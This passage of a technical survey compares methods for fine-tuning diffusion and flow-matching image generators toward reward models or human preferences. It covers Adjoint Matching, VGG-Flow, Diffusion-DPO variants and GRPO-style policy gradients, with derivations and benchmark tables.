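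Other schedules can also make the output independent of the starting noise, but the team proves that only this one lets developers switch to any sampler after training and still draw from the tilted distribution. The extra noise is therefore needed only during fine-tuning. For older diffusion models, the memoryless sampler is the original one from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*.

### Adjoint Matching

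Adjoint Matching turns the control problem into a regression, much like the one in pre-training. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current model from noise to image with the memoryless schedule, and store the samples x_t.
2. Compute the reward gradient at the finished image, g_0 = ∇r(x_0)/β.
3. Carry this gradient back towards the noise through the frozen reference model, using g_(t+h) = g_t − h·(2·J_ref + I/(1 − t))ᵀ·g_t. Here h is the step size and J_ref is the Jacobian of the reference velocity at x_t.
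4. Train the network, at each stored sample, to predict the velocity v_ref(x_t) − (t/(1 − t))·g_t.

The samples and the gradients g_t enter the loss as constants. Step 3 needs a backward pass through the reference network for every sampling step, but each pass is separate, so the computer never has to hold the activations of a whole rollout in memory.

The vector g_t is called the lean adjoint. An exact derivative of the control cost would contain two more terms, which describe how the trained model's correction changes with x_t. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that these terms cancel on average at the optimum, and leave them out. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) explains that the lean adjoint is not in general the true gradient of the rollout, but has the same optimum and takes less computation. If the two terms were restored, the regression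 would give exactly the same gradient as differentiating the control cost through the whole rollout.

The team tested the method on its own text-to-image model, with ImageReward as the reward and roughly equal training time for every method. The table gives averages over three training runs, using the ordinary sampler without added noise. ClipScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, HPSv2 is a preference scorer not used in training, and diversity measures how much the images for one prompt differ.

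| Method | ClipScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.5 |
| ReFL | 30.06 | 23.06 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.07 | 24.06 | 36.5 |
| Adjoint Matching, reward weight 1,000 | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, reward weight 12,500 | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.2 |

At the higher weight, Adjoint Matching scored about the same on HPSv2 as DRaFT-1 and kept about a third more diversity. DRaFT-40 came close to Adjoint Matching on both measures but matched the prompts less well. The regression itself clearly helped, since the HPSv2 score reached only 19.73 when the team solved the same control problem by ordinary backpropagation.

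The reward weight in the table is 1/β. At 12,500, the tilt favours one image over another by a factor of about 270,000 if its ImageReward score is 0.001 higher. Increasing the weight from 1,000 to 12,500 changed the results only moderately. With weights this large, the length of training may do as much as the penalty to limit how far the model moves from the reference. If so, the method still relies partly on early stopping, which it was designed to make unnecessary.

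### Cheaper ways to find the correction

*Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces VGG-Flow, which avoids both the added noise and the step-by-step backward pass. It keeps the ordinary deterministic sampler and penalises the squared difference between the trained and reference velocities along the rollout. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation from control theory then gives the best correction at each noisy state, which is proportional to the gradient of the value. The value is the highest reward still attainable from that state after subtracting the remaining penalty.

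VGG-Flow first approximates this gradient with the reward gradient at the one-step clean estimate. A second network then learns only the error in that approximation, which is easier than learning the whole gradient. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) shows that without the second network, VGG-Flow is a special case of a more general loss.

Liu's team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with VGG-Flow and ReFL for 400 updates each. On HPSv2, the two methods reached almost the same reward (0.386 and 0.387), but VGG-Flow kept more diversity (18.4 against 14.1, from 22.4 before training). With the aesthetic score as the reward, ReFL reached 10.0 and VGG-Flow 8.2, but diversity fell from 23.1 to 5.6 with ReFL and only to 22.1 with VGG-Flow. Because the rewards differed, the team also compared saved versions of the models at equal rewards, and VGG-Flow still did better. However, VGG-Flow does not aim exactly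 at the tilted distribution, because its objective, which Liu's team describes as relaxed, only approximates the KL target.

SERF, described in the previous section, is the simplest of these methods and also comes from the memoryless control problem. Adjoint Matching trains towards v_ref − (t/(1 − t))·g_t, while SERF trains towards v_ref − s·∇r(x_0), where s is the same at all noise levels. SERF therefore drops the factor t/(1 − t) as well as replacing the Jacobian with the identity.

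In the worked example, where the reference is N(0, 1), the exact correction multiplies the average reward gradient by t/((1 − t)² + t²). This multiplier is 1.10 at t = 0.9, 1.00 at t = 0.5 and 0.12 at t = 0.1. A constant of 1 is therefore about right for noisy states but far too strong for nearly clean ones. Passaro and colleagues keep the constant on purpose, because the exact multiplier approaches zero where the model adds fine detail.

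With this reference and a linear reward, SERF converges to the tilt for a reward 1.25 times as strong as the intended one. A smaller s could correct this difference, but not the rotation of the gradient mentioned earlier.

Adding fresh noise to finished images is better justified. The exact tilt changes how often each finished image appears, but not the distribution of noisy states that lead to a given image. At the optimum, noising the finished images in the usual way therefore produces training states with exactly the right distribution.

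The PickScore experiment from the previous section also included Adjoint Matching and VGG-Flow. Passaro's team chose the checkpoint from each run with the PickScore closest to 23.45, and the table again shows averages over three runs. FID here measures distance from the base model's images and does not directly measure quality, so a low value means that training changed the images little.

| Method | PickScore | FID from base | Diversity | GenEval (%) |
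|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 21.54 | – | 0.1280 | 63.3 |
| DRaFT-LV | 23.42 | 221.3 | 0.0627 | 56.1 |
| Adjoint Matching | 23.31 | 191.6 | 0.0588 | 70.8 |
| VGG-Flow | 23.37 | 180.7 | 0.1024 | 63.2 |
| SERF | 23.45 | 144.9 | 0.0954 | 69.0 |

SERF stayed closest to the base model. DRaFT-LV, which has no penalty for departing from the base model, moved furthest from it and became worse at drawing the requested objects, as measured by GenEval. These results support the case for an explicit target, but Adjoint Matching complicates it. Adjoint Matching has the strongest theoretical link to the tilted distribution and had the best GenEval result, yet it produced the least varied images.

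Adjoint Matching also needed about 13 times as much training time as SERF to achieve a comparable gain on HPSv2.1. It ran with only ten sampling steps, which may be too few for a sampler that adds so much noise, so a better-tuned version might narrow the gap in quality.

### Moving outputs instead of reweighting them

Some researchers question the KL penalty itself. Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WTF?!*, point out that a tilt can only reweight what the reference model already produces. In the worked example, the numbers 1 and 3 have the same reward, but the reference produces values near 1 about 55 times as often as values near 3. Every tilt by this reward preserves that ratio. If the best outputs are very rare under the reference model, only an extreme tilt makes them common.

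Their alternative, Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps (WTF), penalises the movement of individual samples. Each sample x moves to whichever point y gives the best balance between reward and the cost of getting there. If the cost in the worked example is half the squared distance, (y − x)²/2, the best destination is halfway between x and 2:

y = (x + 2)/2

The outputs then follow N(1, 1/4), which has the same mean as the tilted distribution but only half the variance. Their average reward is slightly higher, at −0.625 instead of −0.75.

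The actual WTF cost is the smallest squared change in velocity, added up along the path, that would divert the pretrained sampler from its usual path to y. This is the same control problem as in VGG-Flow. Liu's team treats its solution as an approximation to the tilted distribution, whereas Mammadov's team treats it as a target in its own right.

WTF needs a flow map, a network that jumps directly from one noise level to another. A training update starts from noise, jumps to a random noise level, then to a less noisy one, and finally to the finished image. The finished image's reward, minus an estimate of the remaining effort, gives the value of the first intermediate state. The update moves the velocity at that state in the direction that raises this value, and a second loss keeps the long jumps consistent with the new velocities. The large image experiments used the reward gradient at the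 finished image without backpropagating it through the jumps, the same shortcut as in SERF. Training this way raised both reward and diversity.

The team fine-tuned a text-to-image flow map on HPSv2, using about 48 GPU-hours per method. With 50 sampling steps, the score rose from 0.274 to 0.398 for WTF, 0.357 for Adjoint Matching and 0.303 for Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method. Diversity fell from 0.281 to 0.217, 0.210 and 0.250 respectively. WTF matched the best reward of Adjoint Matching with 47 times less compute, and that of Flow-GRPO with 280 times less. With only four sampling steps, the same WTF model scored 0.401 and had a diversity of 0.250.

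These savings exclude the compute needed to make a flow map, which a developer who starts from an ordinary model must do first. The compared methods also differ in both penalty and training algorithm, so the comparison can't show how much the new penalty contributes. On the ImageNet dataset, another flow-map method, VFM, scored slightly lower than WTF on the training reward when both used one step (0.307 against 0.319). VFM scored higher on two scorers that neither method had trained on, including ImageReward (0.860 against 0.612), and its outputs were equally diverse on one of the two diversity measures.

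Moving samples also carries a risk that reweighting does not. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) gives an example with two equal clusters of outputs, centred on −2 and 2, and a reward that peaks at 2. The tilt keeps both clusters but cuts the left one's share to about 11%. Penalising squared distance instead moves every sample halfway towards 2, so the left cluster ends up centred on 0, where the reference produces very little. If the reward is accurate there, these are good outputs that a tilt would have left rare, but if it is inaccurate, the model now produces unusual outputs that the reward overrates.

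### Which targets are within reach

The measure of closeness also affects how hard the target is to sample from. Moitra's team studies this for inference-time alignment, which steers a frozen model as it generates. They assume a perfect pretrained model and ask which rewards allow a polynomial-time algorithm.

Their earlier paper, *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (2026), finds that tilts with linear rewards are always easy to sample from. The algorithm runs the pretrained model on a shifted input and adds a constant to its prediction. Rewards that curve upwards along a few directions are also manageable, because their tilts can be built from linear ones.

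Sampling from the tilted distribution can be intractable even if the reward curves downwards and depends on a single direction. The proof uses a reference model that outputs lists of +1s and −1s, all equally likely. The reward multiplies each sign by a given whole number, adds up the results, and heavily penalises any total other than zero. For the numbers 3, 1 and 2, the signs +, − and − give zero. Finding such signs means splitting the numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is a classic NP-hard problem. A fast sampler would solve it quickly, contrary to a standard conjecture in computer science. The proof needs extremely large numbers, so it does not rule out an algorithm that slows down only as the reward becomes steeper.

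The reward in the worked example, −(x − 2)²/2, also curves downwards, but it was easy to handle only because the reference was a bell curve. Moitra and colleagues show that a penalty on squared distance avoids this difficulty for every concave reward (one that never curves upwards). Each sample then only has to move to the maximum of a function with a single peak.

| Reward | Tilt (KL penalty) | Movement (squared-distance penalty) |
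|---|---|---|
| Linear | fast | fast |
| Convex, depends on a few directions | fast | fast |
| Concave | can be intractable | fast |

The restriction to "a few" directions in the middle row matters because the running time grows exponentially with the number of directions. Neural reward models are usually neither convex nor concave and depend on many directions, so these guarantees do not cover them. The hardness result also applies to fine-tuning, because a method that always reached the tilted distribution quickly would itself provide a fast sampler, which can't exist in the worst case. The theory of Adjoint Matching is consistent with this, since it identifies the right solution but does not bound how long training takes to find it.

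Practical approximations can also miss the target in a predictable way. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) analyses a common form of inference-time guidance. Exact guidance at a noisy state averages exp(r/β) over all the finished outputs that could follow, but many programs use just one. In the worked example, the paper's formulas show that this shortcut gives N(1.45, 0.37), where the target is N(1, 0.5). The outputs move too far towards the reward's peak and lose too much variety, even though the reward is smooth and simple. Using more samples reduces the error very slowly. For a Gaussian reference, lowering the reward weight at noisy states removes the error without extra computation.

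Adjoint Matching avoids this error in principle, because it averages gradients over rollouts of the model being trained, and at the optimum those rollouts follow the tilted distribution.

The same guidance works poorly when outputs fall into separate clusters. Suppose the reference model produces outputs from two clusters equally often, and the reward is constant within each cluster but much higher in one. The exact tilt would produce outputs from the better cluster almost every time. But the reward gradient is zero within both clusters, so the guidance has no effect and each cluster still appears half the time. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that generating several outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward solves this problem without a gradient. With five outputs, the chance of getting one from the better cluster is about 97%.

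## The case for writing preferences into the denoising loss

Direct reward backpropagation and the target-distribution methods both need a reward function, and most of them generate new images throughout training. Many of these reward functions are models of people's choices between images. A third approach is to skip the reward model and train the image generator directly on those choices. *RealDPO* (2025) argues that this avoids the complexity and possible biases of a learned reward model.

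The best-known method, Diffusion-DPO, comes from a 2024 paper by Bram Wallace and colleagues. It learns from preference pairs, each with two stored images for one prompt and a record of which one a judge preferred. Each update adds noise to both images and measures how well the model predicts that noise. Because updates don't run the sampler, each image takes about as much compute as in ordinary training, plus one prediction from the frozen reference model. Wang, Ermon and colleagues add in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) that methods which generate images during training are hard to run in parallel because they tie generation, scoring and updating together.

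### From a choice to a denoising error

The derivation begins with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options. A judge picks image x_w over image x_l with probability

P(x_w preferred to x_l) = σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c))

Here r is the reward the judge implicitly assigns, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

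The next ingredient is the reward-tilted distribution p* from the previous section. Solving its formula for the reward gives

r(x, c) = β·log( p*(x | c) / p_ref(x | c) ) + β·log Z(c)

The last term is the same for both images, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues developed for language models, puts the trained model p_θ in place of p* and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible:

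loss = −log σ( β·log(p_θ(x_w | c)/p_ref(x_w | c)) − β·log(p_θ(x_l | c)/p_ref(x_l | c)) )

The reward has disappeared from the formula, but a diffusion model cannot easily compute p_θ(x | c). Many denoising paths can end in the same image, and its likelihood adds up all of them. Diffusion-DPO avoids this sum in three steps:

1. It assigns the reward to a whole denoising path, so that the log-ratio splits into one term per step. Jensen's inequality then gives an upper bound on the loss, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains, and training can estimate this bound from one random step at a time.
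2. It replaces the paths that the model would have taken to a stored image, which are unknown, with paths made by adding noise to that image. This is an approximation.
3. It uses the fact that both models' steps are Gaussian with the same variance, which turns each log-ratio into a difference between squared errors.

For each image, let L be the trained model's error minus the reference model's error on the same noisy state:

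L = ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε‖² − ‖ε_ref(x_t, t, c) − ε‖²

The Diffusion-DPO loss is then

loss = −log σ(−β·(L_w − L_l))

A negative L means the trained model denoises the image better than the reference model. The constant β now also absorbs the number of steps and other fixed factors.

Flow-matching models need one more step, because a deterministic sampler gives no probabilities for individual updates. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an equivalent sampler that adds noise, and arrives at the same loss with velocity errors in place of noise errors. Jie Liu and colleagues had already introduced a flow-matching version, FlowDPO, for video generators in 2025.

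### How the loss can fall while the model gets worse

The loss depends only on the difference between L_w and L_l. With β = 50, it behaves as follows:

| | L_w (preferred) | L_l (rejected) | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred image improves | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.04 | 0.127 |
| Both images get worse | +0.01 | +0.07 | −0.06 | 0.049 |

The last row has the lowest loss, even though the model now denoises the preferred image worse than it did before training, because its denoising of the rejected image has worsened more.

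Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Diffusion-SDPO* when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The difference between L_w and L_l moved in the intended direction, but both losses rose. With longer training, the images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts.

According to Li and colleagues, each gradient update performs ordinary training on the preferred image and the reverse on the rejected one. The squared error on the preferred image cannot fall below zero, and a pretrained model has little room left to improve, but the error on the rejected image can grow without limit. It is therefore easier to lower the loss by making the prediction for the rejected image worse. Because the two images share a prompt and a network, a change that worsens the prediction for one often worsens it for the other.

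*FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the strength of this push matters. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on preferred images alone gave a GenEval score of 72% and an ImageReward score of 1.03. Also subtracting the error on rejected images, with a weight of 0.1, raised these to 77% and 1.07. With a weight of 1, GenEval fell to 70% and ImageReward to −0.28, and with a weight of 10 training diverged.

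### Limiting the push away from rejected images

Diffusion-SDPO, the method of Fu and colleagues, scales down the rejected image's gradient whenever it threatens the preferred image. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of L_w and L_l with respect to the network's predictions, and let κ be the factor applied to g_l. To a first approximation, L_w cannot rise if

κ ≤ ‖g_w‖² / (g_w · g_l)

If g_w · g_l is zero or negative, the push does no harm and κ stays at 1. Otherwise the program multiplies this limit by a safety factor, 1 − μ, and caps the result at 1. The exact condition uses gradients with respect to the network's weights, but the version that needs less computation scored almost the same and added only a second to a 183-second training step.

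On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the team set μ to 0.9. If the two gradients are equal, the rejected image then counts only a tenth as much as the preferred one, so the method is close to ordinary training on preferred images. The safeguard also helped Ovis-U1, a newer 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images. Its HPSv2 score rose from 0.2986 to 0.3082, compared with 0.2997 for Diffusion-DPO.

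Diffusion LAIR, from Austin Wang and colleagues, instead gives every image a finite target. It takes all N images for a prompt, scores them with PickScore and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Each image's weight a_i is its share minus 1/N, so better images have positive weights and worse ones negative weights. In the notation used here, and with the noise-level weighting set to 1, the loss is

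Σ a_i·L_i + (λ/N)·Σ L_i²

The squared term penalises large changes in either direction, and the minimum is at L_i = −N·a_i/(2λ). For two images with shares of 90% and 10% and λ = 10, the targets are −0.04 and +0.04. The second row of the earlier table now has a loss of −0.012 and the third row has a loss of 0.001, so training no longer favours making both images worse.

LAIR loses one of the original advantages of this approach because it needs a reward model to score the images, though it does not need the model's gradient. The scores added little beyond identifying the best image. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version given only the identity of the highest-scoring image reached 0.780 on ImageReward, compared with 0.811 for the full method. A version given the complete ranking but not the gaps between scores reached only 0.579.

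Han's team bounds the push in another way. FlowCPO keeps a slowly moving average of the trained model, v_old, and builds two velocities from it:

- v_old + b·(v_θ − v_old), which it trains on preferred images
- v_old − b·(v_θ − v_old), its mirror image, which it trains on rejected images

Suppose b = 1, v_old is −1.0 and the correct velocity for a rejected image is −0.6. The mirrored velocity matches it when v_θ = −1.4, which is 0.4 farther than v_old from the rejected image's velocity. The loss then pushes v_θ no further until v_old moves toward it. Both terms are squared errors, so their sum cannot fall below zero, whereas a simplified form of the FlowDPO loss has no lower limit.

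This loss follows from the direction of the KL divergence. Methods such as FlowDPO implicitly minimise a divergence averaged over the model's own outputs, while FlowCPO averages over the preferred and rejected images, which a fixed dataset can supply. Under certain smoothness conditions, the flow-matching errors give an upper bound on that divergence. FlowCPO also diverged when the rejected images had a weight of 10, so a bounded loss does not guarantee stable training.

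### Changing the update weight and the measure of error

Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the size of the updates. Diffusion-DPO weights each pair's gradient by β·σ(β·(L_w − L_l)). At β = 2,500, their example value, the weight is about 2,480 when L_w − L_l is +0.002 and only 17 when it is −0.002. Developers need learning rates near 10⁻⁸ to keep training stable under the large weights, and pairs almost stop contributing once the model has separated them. Training then appears to have converged before the model has refined the images' details.

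Linear-DPO replaces this weight with one that varies linearly from 0.01 to 1, so every pair keeps some influence. It also moves the reference model's parameters 0.5% of the way toward the trained model's at each update. This allows training to continue longer, but without a fixed reference, the reward-tilted distribution no longer describes where training should end. Linear-DPO also doesn't protect the preferred image, since it still pushes equally hard on the preferred and rejected images.

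Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) question the training target in the loss above. The model has to predict the particular noise mixed into a stored image, although the best prediction at a noisy state is an average over many possible images. In *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, they replace that noise with the predictions of two other models, one representing good denoising and one representing bad. Developers can make these models by fine-tuning one copy of the generator on preferred images and another on rejected ones. Alternatively, they can use the reference model for both predictions, with the full prompt for the good one and a damaged prompt for the bad one.

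Kim's team made damaged prompts by deleting 40% to 70% of the words, then trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on image pairs generated from the full and damaged prompts, without human judgements. The model's GenEval score rose from 42.5% to 48.4% with Diffusion-DPO and to 50.5% with the stepwise targets. These targets address only part of the mismatch, because the noisy states still come from adding noise to stored images instead of from real rollouts.

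Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a geometric explanation in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Natural images fill only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and Diffusion-DPO penalises an error equally whether it points along this surface or away from it. In a toy experiment, the team trained a model on points around a circle in 32 dimensions and marked the right half as preferred. Diffusion-DPO moved the outputs to the right, but many of them left the circle.

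Their method, APO, measures an error δ as

‖δ‖² + λ·‖J_refᵀ·δ‖²

where J_ref is the Jacobian of the reference model's noise prediction. The second term is large in directions where that prediction changes quickly, which tend to lead off the surface. One extra forward pass of the reference model is enough to estimate it. The team also tracked FID against real photographs during training. It rose under Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-SDPO, but fell from about 20 to 16.7 under APO on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

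Forty people also compared images from SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, with images from versions trained with Diffusion-DPO and APO. They preferred APO in 78% of comparisons for realism and 76% for aesthetic quality. The geometric account is incomplete, though, because APO uses the same measure for rejected images. The loss rewards larger errors on those images, so APO also encourages errors in the directions it is supposed to protect.

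### Comparison with training on preferred images alone

Four of these teams tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts from the same benchmark, HPSv2. The table shows their ImageReward scores, which none of the methods used in training. Settings differ between teams, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Team | Untrained | Preferred images only | Diffusion-DPO | Team's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
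| Fu and colleagues | −0.05 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.62 (Diffusion-SDPO) |
| Li and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.85 (Linear-DPO) |
| Lei Wang and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.69 (APO) |
| Austin Wang and colleagues | 0.10 | – | 0.31 | 0.84 (LAIR) |

Diffusion-DPO improved on the base model in every comparison. But ordinary training on the preferred images did much better wherever teams tested it, and it also beat Diffusion-SDPO. On this model, Diffusion-DPO's use of rejected images seems to have hurt more than it helped.

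The result reverses on SDXL. Li's team found that training on preferred images alone lowered the HPSv2 score from 0.2849 to 0.2824, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 0.2907 and Linear-DPO to 0.2924. Fu's team found the same pattern. All these runs used Pick-a-Pic v2, whose 851,293 pairs come from early generators and include many images by models weaker than SDXL. Imitating the better of two weak images makes SDXL worse, but the difference between them still indicates what people like. These results are the strongest evidence for using pairs, although the gains on SDXL are small.

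A method that uses little compute per update can still use a lot in total if it needs many updates. Lei Wang's team needed 206 GPU-hours to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO and 113 with APO, mainly because APO needed 900 updates instead of about 2,000. LAIR took about 24 GPU-hours, and SERF took about three on a newer model.

### Whether the bound can stand in for the likelihood

Denoising errors do not give the likelihood itself. They give a lower bound on its logarithm:

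bound = log p_θ(x) − gap, where gap ≥ 0

*DiPOD* (2026) notes that the gap disappears only for a perfectly trained model, under idealised assumptions. The gap matters because training can change it as well as the likelihood. *GenPO++* (2026) shows that an update can even change the gap without changing the likelihood.

*Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) argues in defence that raising the bound makes an output more likely and narrows the gap, and that both effects are useful. All three papers concern reinforcement learning, but the same algebra applies to preference pairs. There, the defence covers only the preferred image, because Diffusion-DPO lowers the bound for the rejected one. The model can lower that bound by widening the gap, which makes it worse at denoising the rejected image but just as likely to generate it. Methods that limit the push on rejected images, such as Diffusion-SDPO,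 therefore also reduce this problem.

The practical evidence is mixed and comes mostly from text. *GDSD* (2026) reports that using the bound in place of the likelihood in reinforcement learning for diffusion language models adds a bias that can make training collapse. But *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes making the same substitution to train a large diffusion language model with DPO on 1.5 million preference pairs.

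### Old pairs and a changed model

Diffusion-DPO does not use the images the model generates during training. If the model starts producing oversaturated images, the loss cannot reflect this fault unless the stored pairs contain examples of it.

Han's team tested how much the origin of the pairs matters. In one setting, the reference model generated both images in each pair. In the other, the pairs came from a public dataset of images from other generators. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The text score measures how accurately the model draws requested words.

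| Source of pairs | Method | GenEval (%) | Text score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained | 59 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Reference model | Preferred images only | 74 | 0.70 | 1.06 |
| Reference model | FlowDPO | 81 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| Reference model | FlowCPO | 84 | 0.87 | 1.25 |
| Other models | Preferred images only | 67 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Other models | FlowDPO | 61 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Other models | FlowCPO (b = 1) | 70 | 0.56 | 1.02 |

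The two groups are not directly comparable, because the first used a separately trained model for each type of test and the second used one model for all of them, but the order within each group is still informative. FlowDPO did better on GenEval and text than training on preferred images alone when the pairs came from the reference model, but worse on all three measures when they came from elsewhere. One likely reason is that a model's own rejected images show the mistakes it makes, while another generator's may not.

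Generating the pairs with the reference model requires rollouts only once, before training starts, but the pairs become outdated as the model changes. Keeping them current would require generating and judging new images throughout training, which Diffusion-DPO was meant to avoid.

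## The case for using reward scores without their gradients

Some criteria are easy to check but hard to differentiate. A program can count the giraffes in an image or read the words on a sign, but its answer doesn't change smoothly with the pixels. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores rendered text by dividing the number of single-character corrections it needs by the length of the requested text, then subtracting the result from 1. A sign that should read OPEN but reads OPFN scores 0.75. A tiny change to the pixels usually leaves the reading the same, so the reward gradient is zero almost everywhere.

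Supporters of score-only training want a method that works with any reward a computer can calculate. For example, Black and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each generated image, then scored how well the description matched the prompt. Another argument, which Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) make in *DanceGRPO*, is that differentiating a reward model takes a lot of memory when the outputs are videos.

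### Turning a score into a direction

A policy gradient treats each denoising step as a random action:

x_(i−1) = μ_θ(x_i) + s_i·z

Here μ_θ is the mean that the network predicts for the next sample, z is fresh Gaussian noise and s_i is the size of that noise. The probability of each step therefore has a simple formula, although the probability of the finished image does not. The score-function identity uses these step probabilities to find the gradient of the average reward:

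∇_θ E[r(x_0)] = E[ r(x_0) · Σ_i ∇_θ log p_θ(x_(i−1) | x_i) ]

The identity follows from the rule ∇p = p·∇log p. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of its step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The reward multiplies this sum, and nothing differentiates it. For a Gaussian step, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean is

(x_(i−1) − μ_θ(x_i)) / s_i²

The update moves the mean towards where the noise took the sample if the reward is positive, and away from it if the reward is negative. It treats x_i as given, so it involves no product of Jacobians, and the computer can process one step at a time.

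Raw scores make poor weights. If every reward is positive, training reinforces every rollout, including the bad ones. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from language-model training, instead compares several outputs for the same prompt. The advantage of output j is

A_j = (r_j − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If four outputs score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the outputs' advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the steps that produced the first and fourth outputs more likely and the steps that produced the other two less likely. If all four scores were equal, the prompt would contribute nothing to training.

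This formula also exaggerates small differences, since scores of 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.501 give the same four advantages as the earlier example. *CANDOR* (2026) notes that the Flow-GRPO code actually divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If that were 0.4, the advantages would be ±1.25 in the earlier example and about ±0.001 in this one.

Generating rollouts is expensive, so developers usually take several updates from each set. The program multiplies each advantage by ρ, the step's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. It then maximises

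min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where ε is a small constant. The clipping removes the incentive to change a step's probability much further in one round.

### The first policy gradients for diffusion

A slightly earlier score-only method, reward-weighted regression, trains the model on its own outputs and gives more weight to those with higher scores. It treats the whole image as one action and uses the denoising loss in place of the image's unknown likelihood. Black and colleagues introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which replaces this approximation with the exact probability of each denoising step. DDPO clearly outperformed reward-weighted regression, even when the older method alternated repeatedly between generating images and training on them.

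The published DDPO results for the aesthetic score call for some caution, because Clark and colleagues report that the original implementation of that reward had a bug. They used corrected results from Black's team in their own speed comparison.

At the same time, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) developed DPOK, a similar method with an added KL penalty. They proved that the divergence between the finished images is at most the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, so penalising the sum also limits how far the images can move. When they used ImageReward to train Stable Diffusion, DPOK generally gave better prompt matching and image quality than supervised fine-tuning.

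Xue and colleagues report that both methods become unstable on large prompt sets, such as those with more than 100 prompts, although Black's team had trained on up to 398 at once. In Xue's comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, DDPO raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.239 to 0.297, while ReFL raised it to 0.357.

### Making a deterministic sampler random

DDPO and DPOK used samplers that add noise at every step. Flow-matching models normally use the Euler sampler, which always makes the same move from a given state, so training has no action probabilities to adjust. Rollouts for the same prompt differ only in their starting noise.

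Jie Liu and colleagues solved this with an equivalent random sampler:

x_(i−1) = x_i − h·v − h·(σ²/(2t))·ε̂ + σ·√h·z

The first two terms are the Euler update. In the third, ε̂ = x_i + (1 − t)·v is the network's estimate of the noise in the sample. Each step removes some extra noise and replaces it with fresh noise. With small steps, the samples at every noise level have the same distribution as under the original sampler. The team set σ to 0.7·√(t/(1 − t)), which gives about a quarter of the noise variance in Adjoint Matching's memoryless schedule.

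In the toy pixel rollout from the first section, the sample at t = 0.75 was 0.60, and the Euler update always took it to 0.49. The random sampler draws the next value from a normal distribution with mean 0.31 and standard deviation 0.61. For a reward that favours black pixels, the exact gradient gave the early steps almost no signal. But with the random sampler, some rollouts from the same state end with a black pixel, and training can reinforce the steps that led to it.

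When Jie Liu's team lowered the noise factor from 0.7 to 0.1, the reward rose more slowly because the rollouts explored too little. Raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 brought no further benefit, and still more noise ruined the images and left every reward at zero.

### Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO

Flow-GRPO combines this sampler with group advantages and a KL penalty. Jie Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 24 A800 processors, with 24 images per prompt. They used 10 steps per rollout in training instead of the 40 used in evaluation, which made training more than four times faster. The 10-step images had visible colour and detail faults, but they were still usable because training depends only on which images in a group are better.

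The GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%, and text accuracy from 59% to 92%. Since GenEval was also the training reward, tests on unfamiliar prompts are more informative. On 20 kinds of object left out of training, the score rose from 64% to 90%. A model trained to draw two to four objects also improved at drawing five or six, from 13% to 48%. GenEval reached 95% with or without the KL penalty, but a separate image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it.

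In DanceGRPO, Xue and colleagues applied the same idea to older diffusion models and to video. They train on a random 60% of the steps in each rollout and omit the KL penalty by default. All rollouts for a prompt start from the same noise, because different starting noise made video training unstable. Using eight H800 processors, DanceGRPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's HPSv2.1 score from 0.239 to 0.365, slightly above ReFL's score.

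In text-to-video experiments on 64 processors, HunyuanVideo's motion score rose from 1.37 to 3.85, which the paper reports as a 181% improvement. That percentage means little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary and some models have negative scores. Human artists also preferred the trained models' images and videos, which is more useful evidence.

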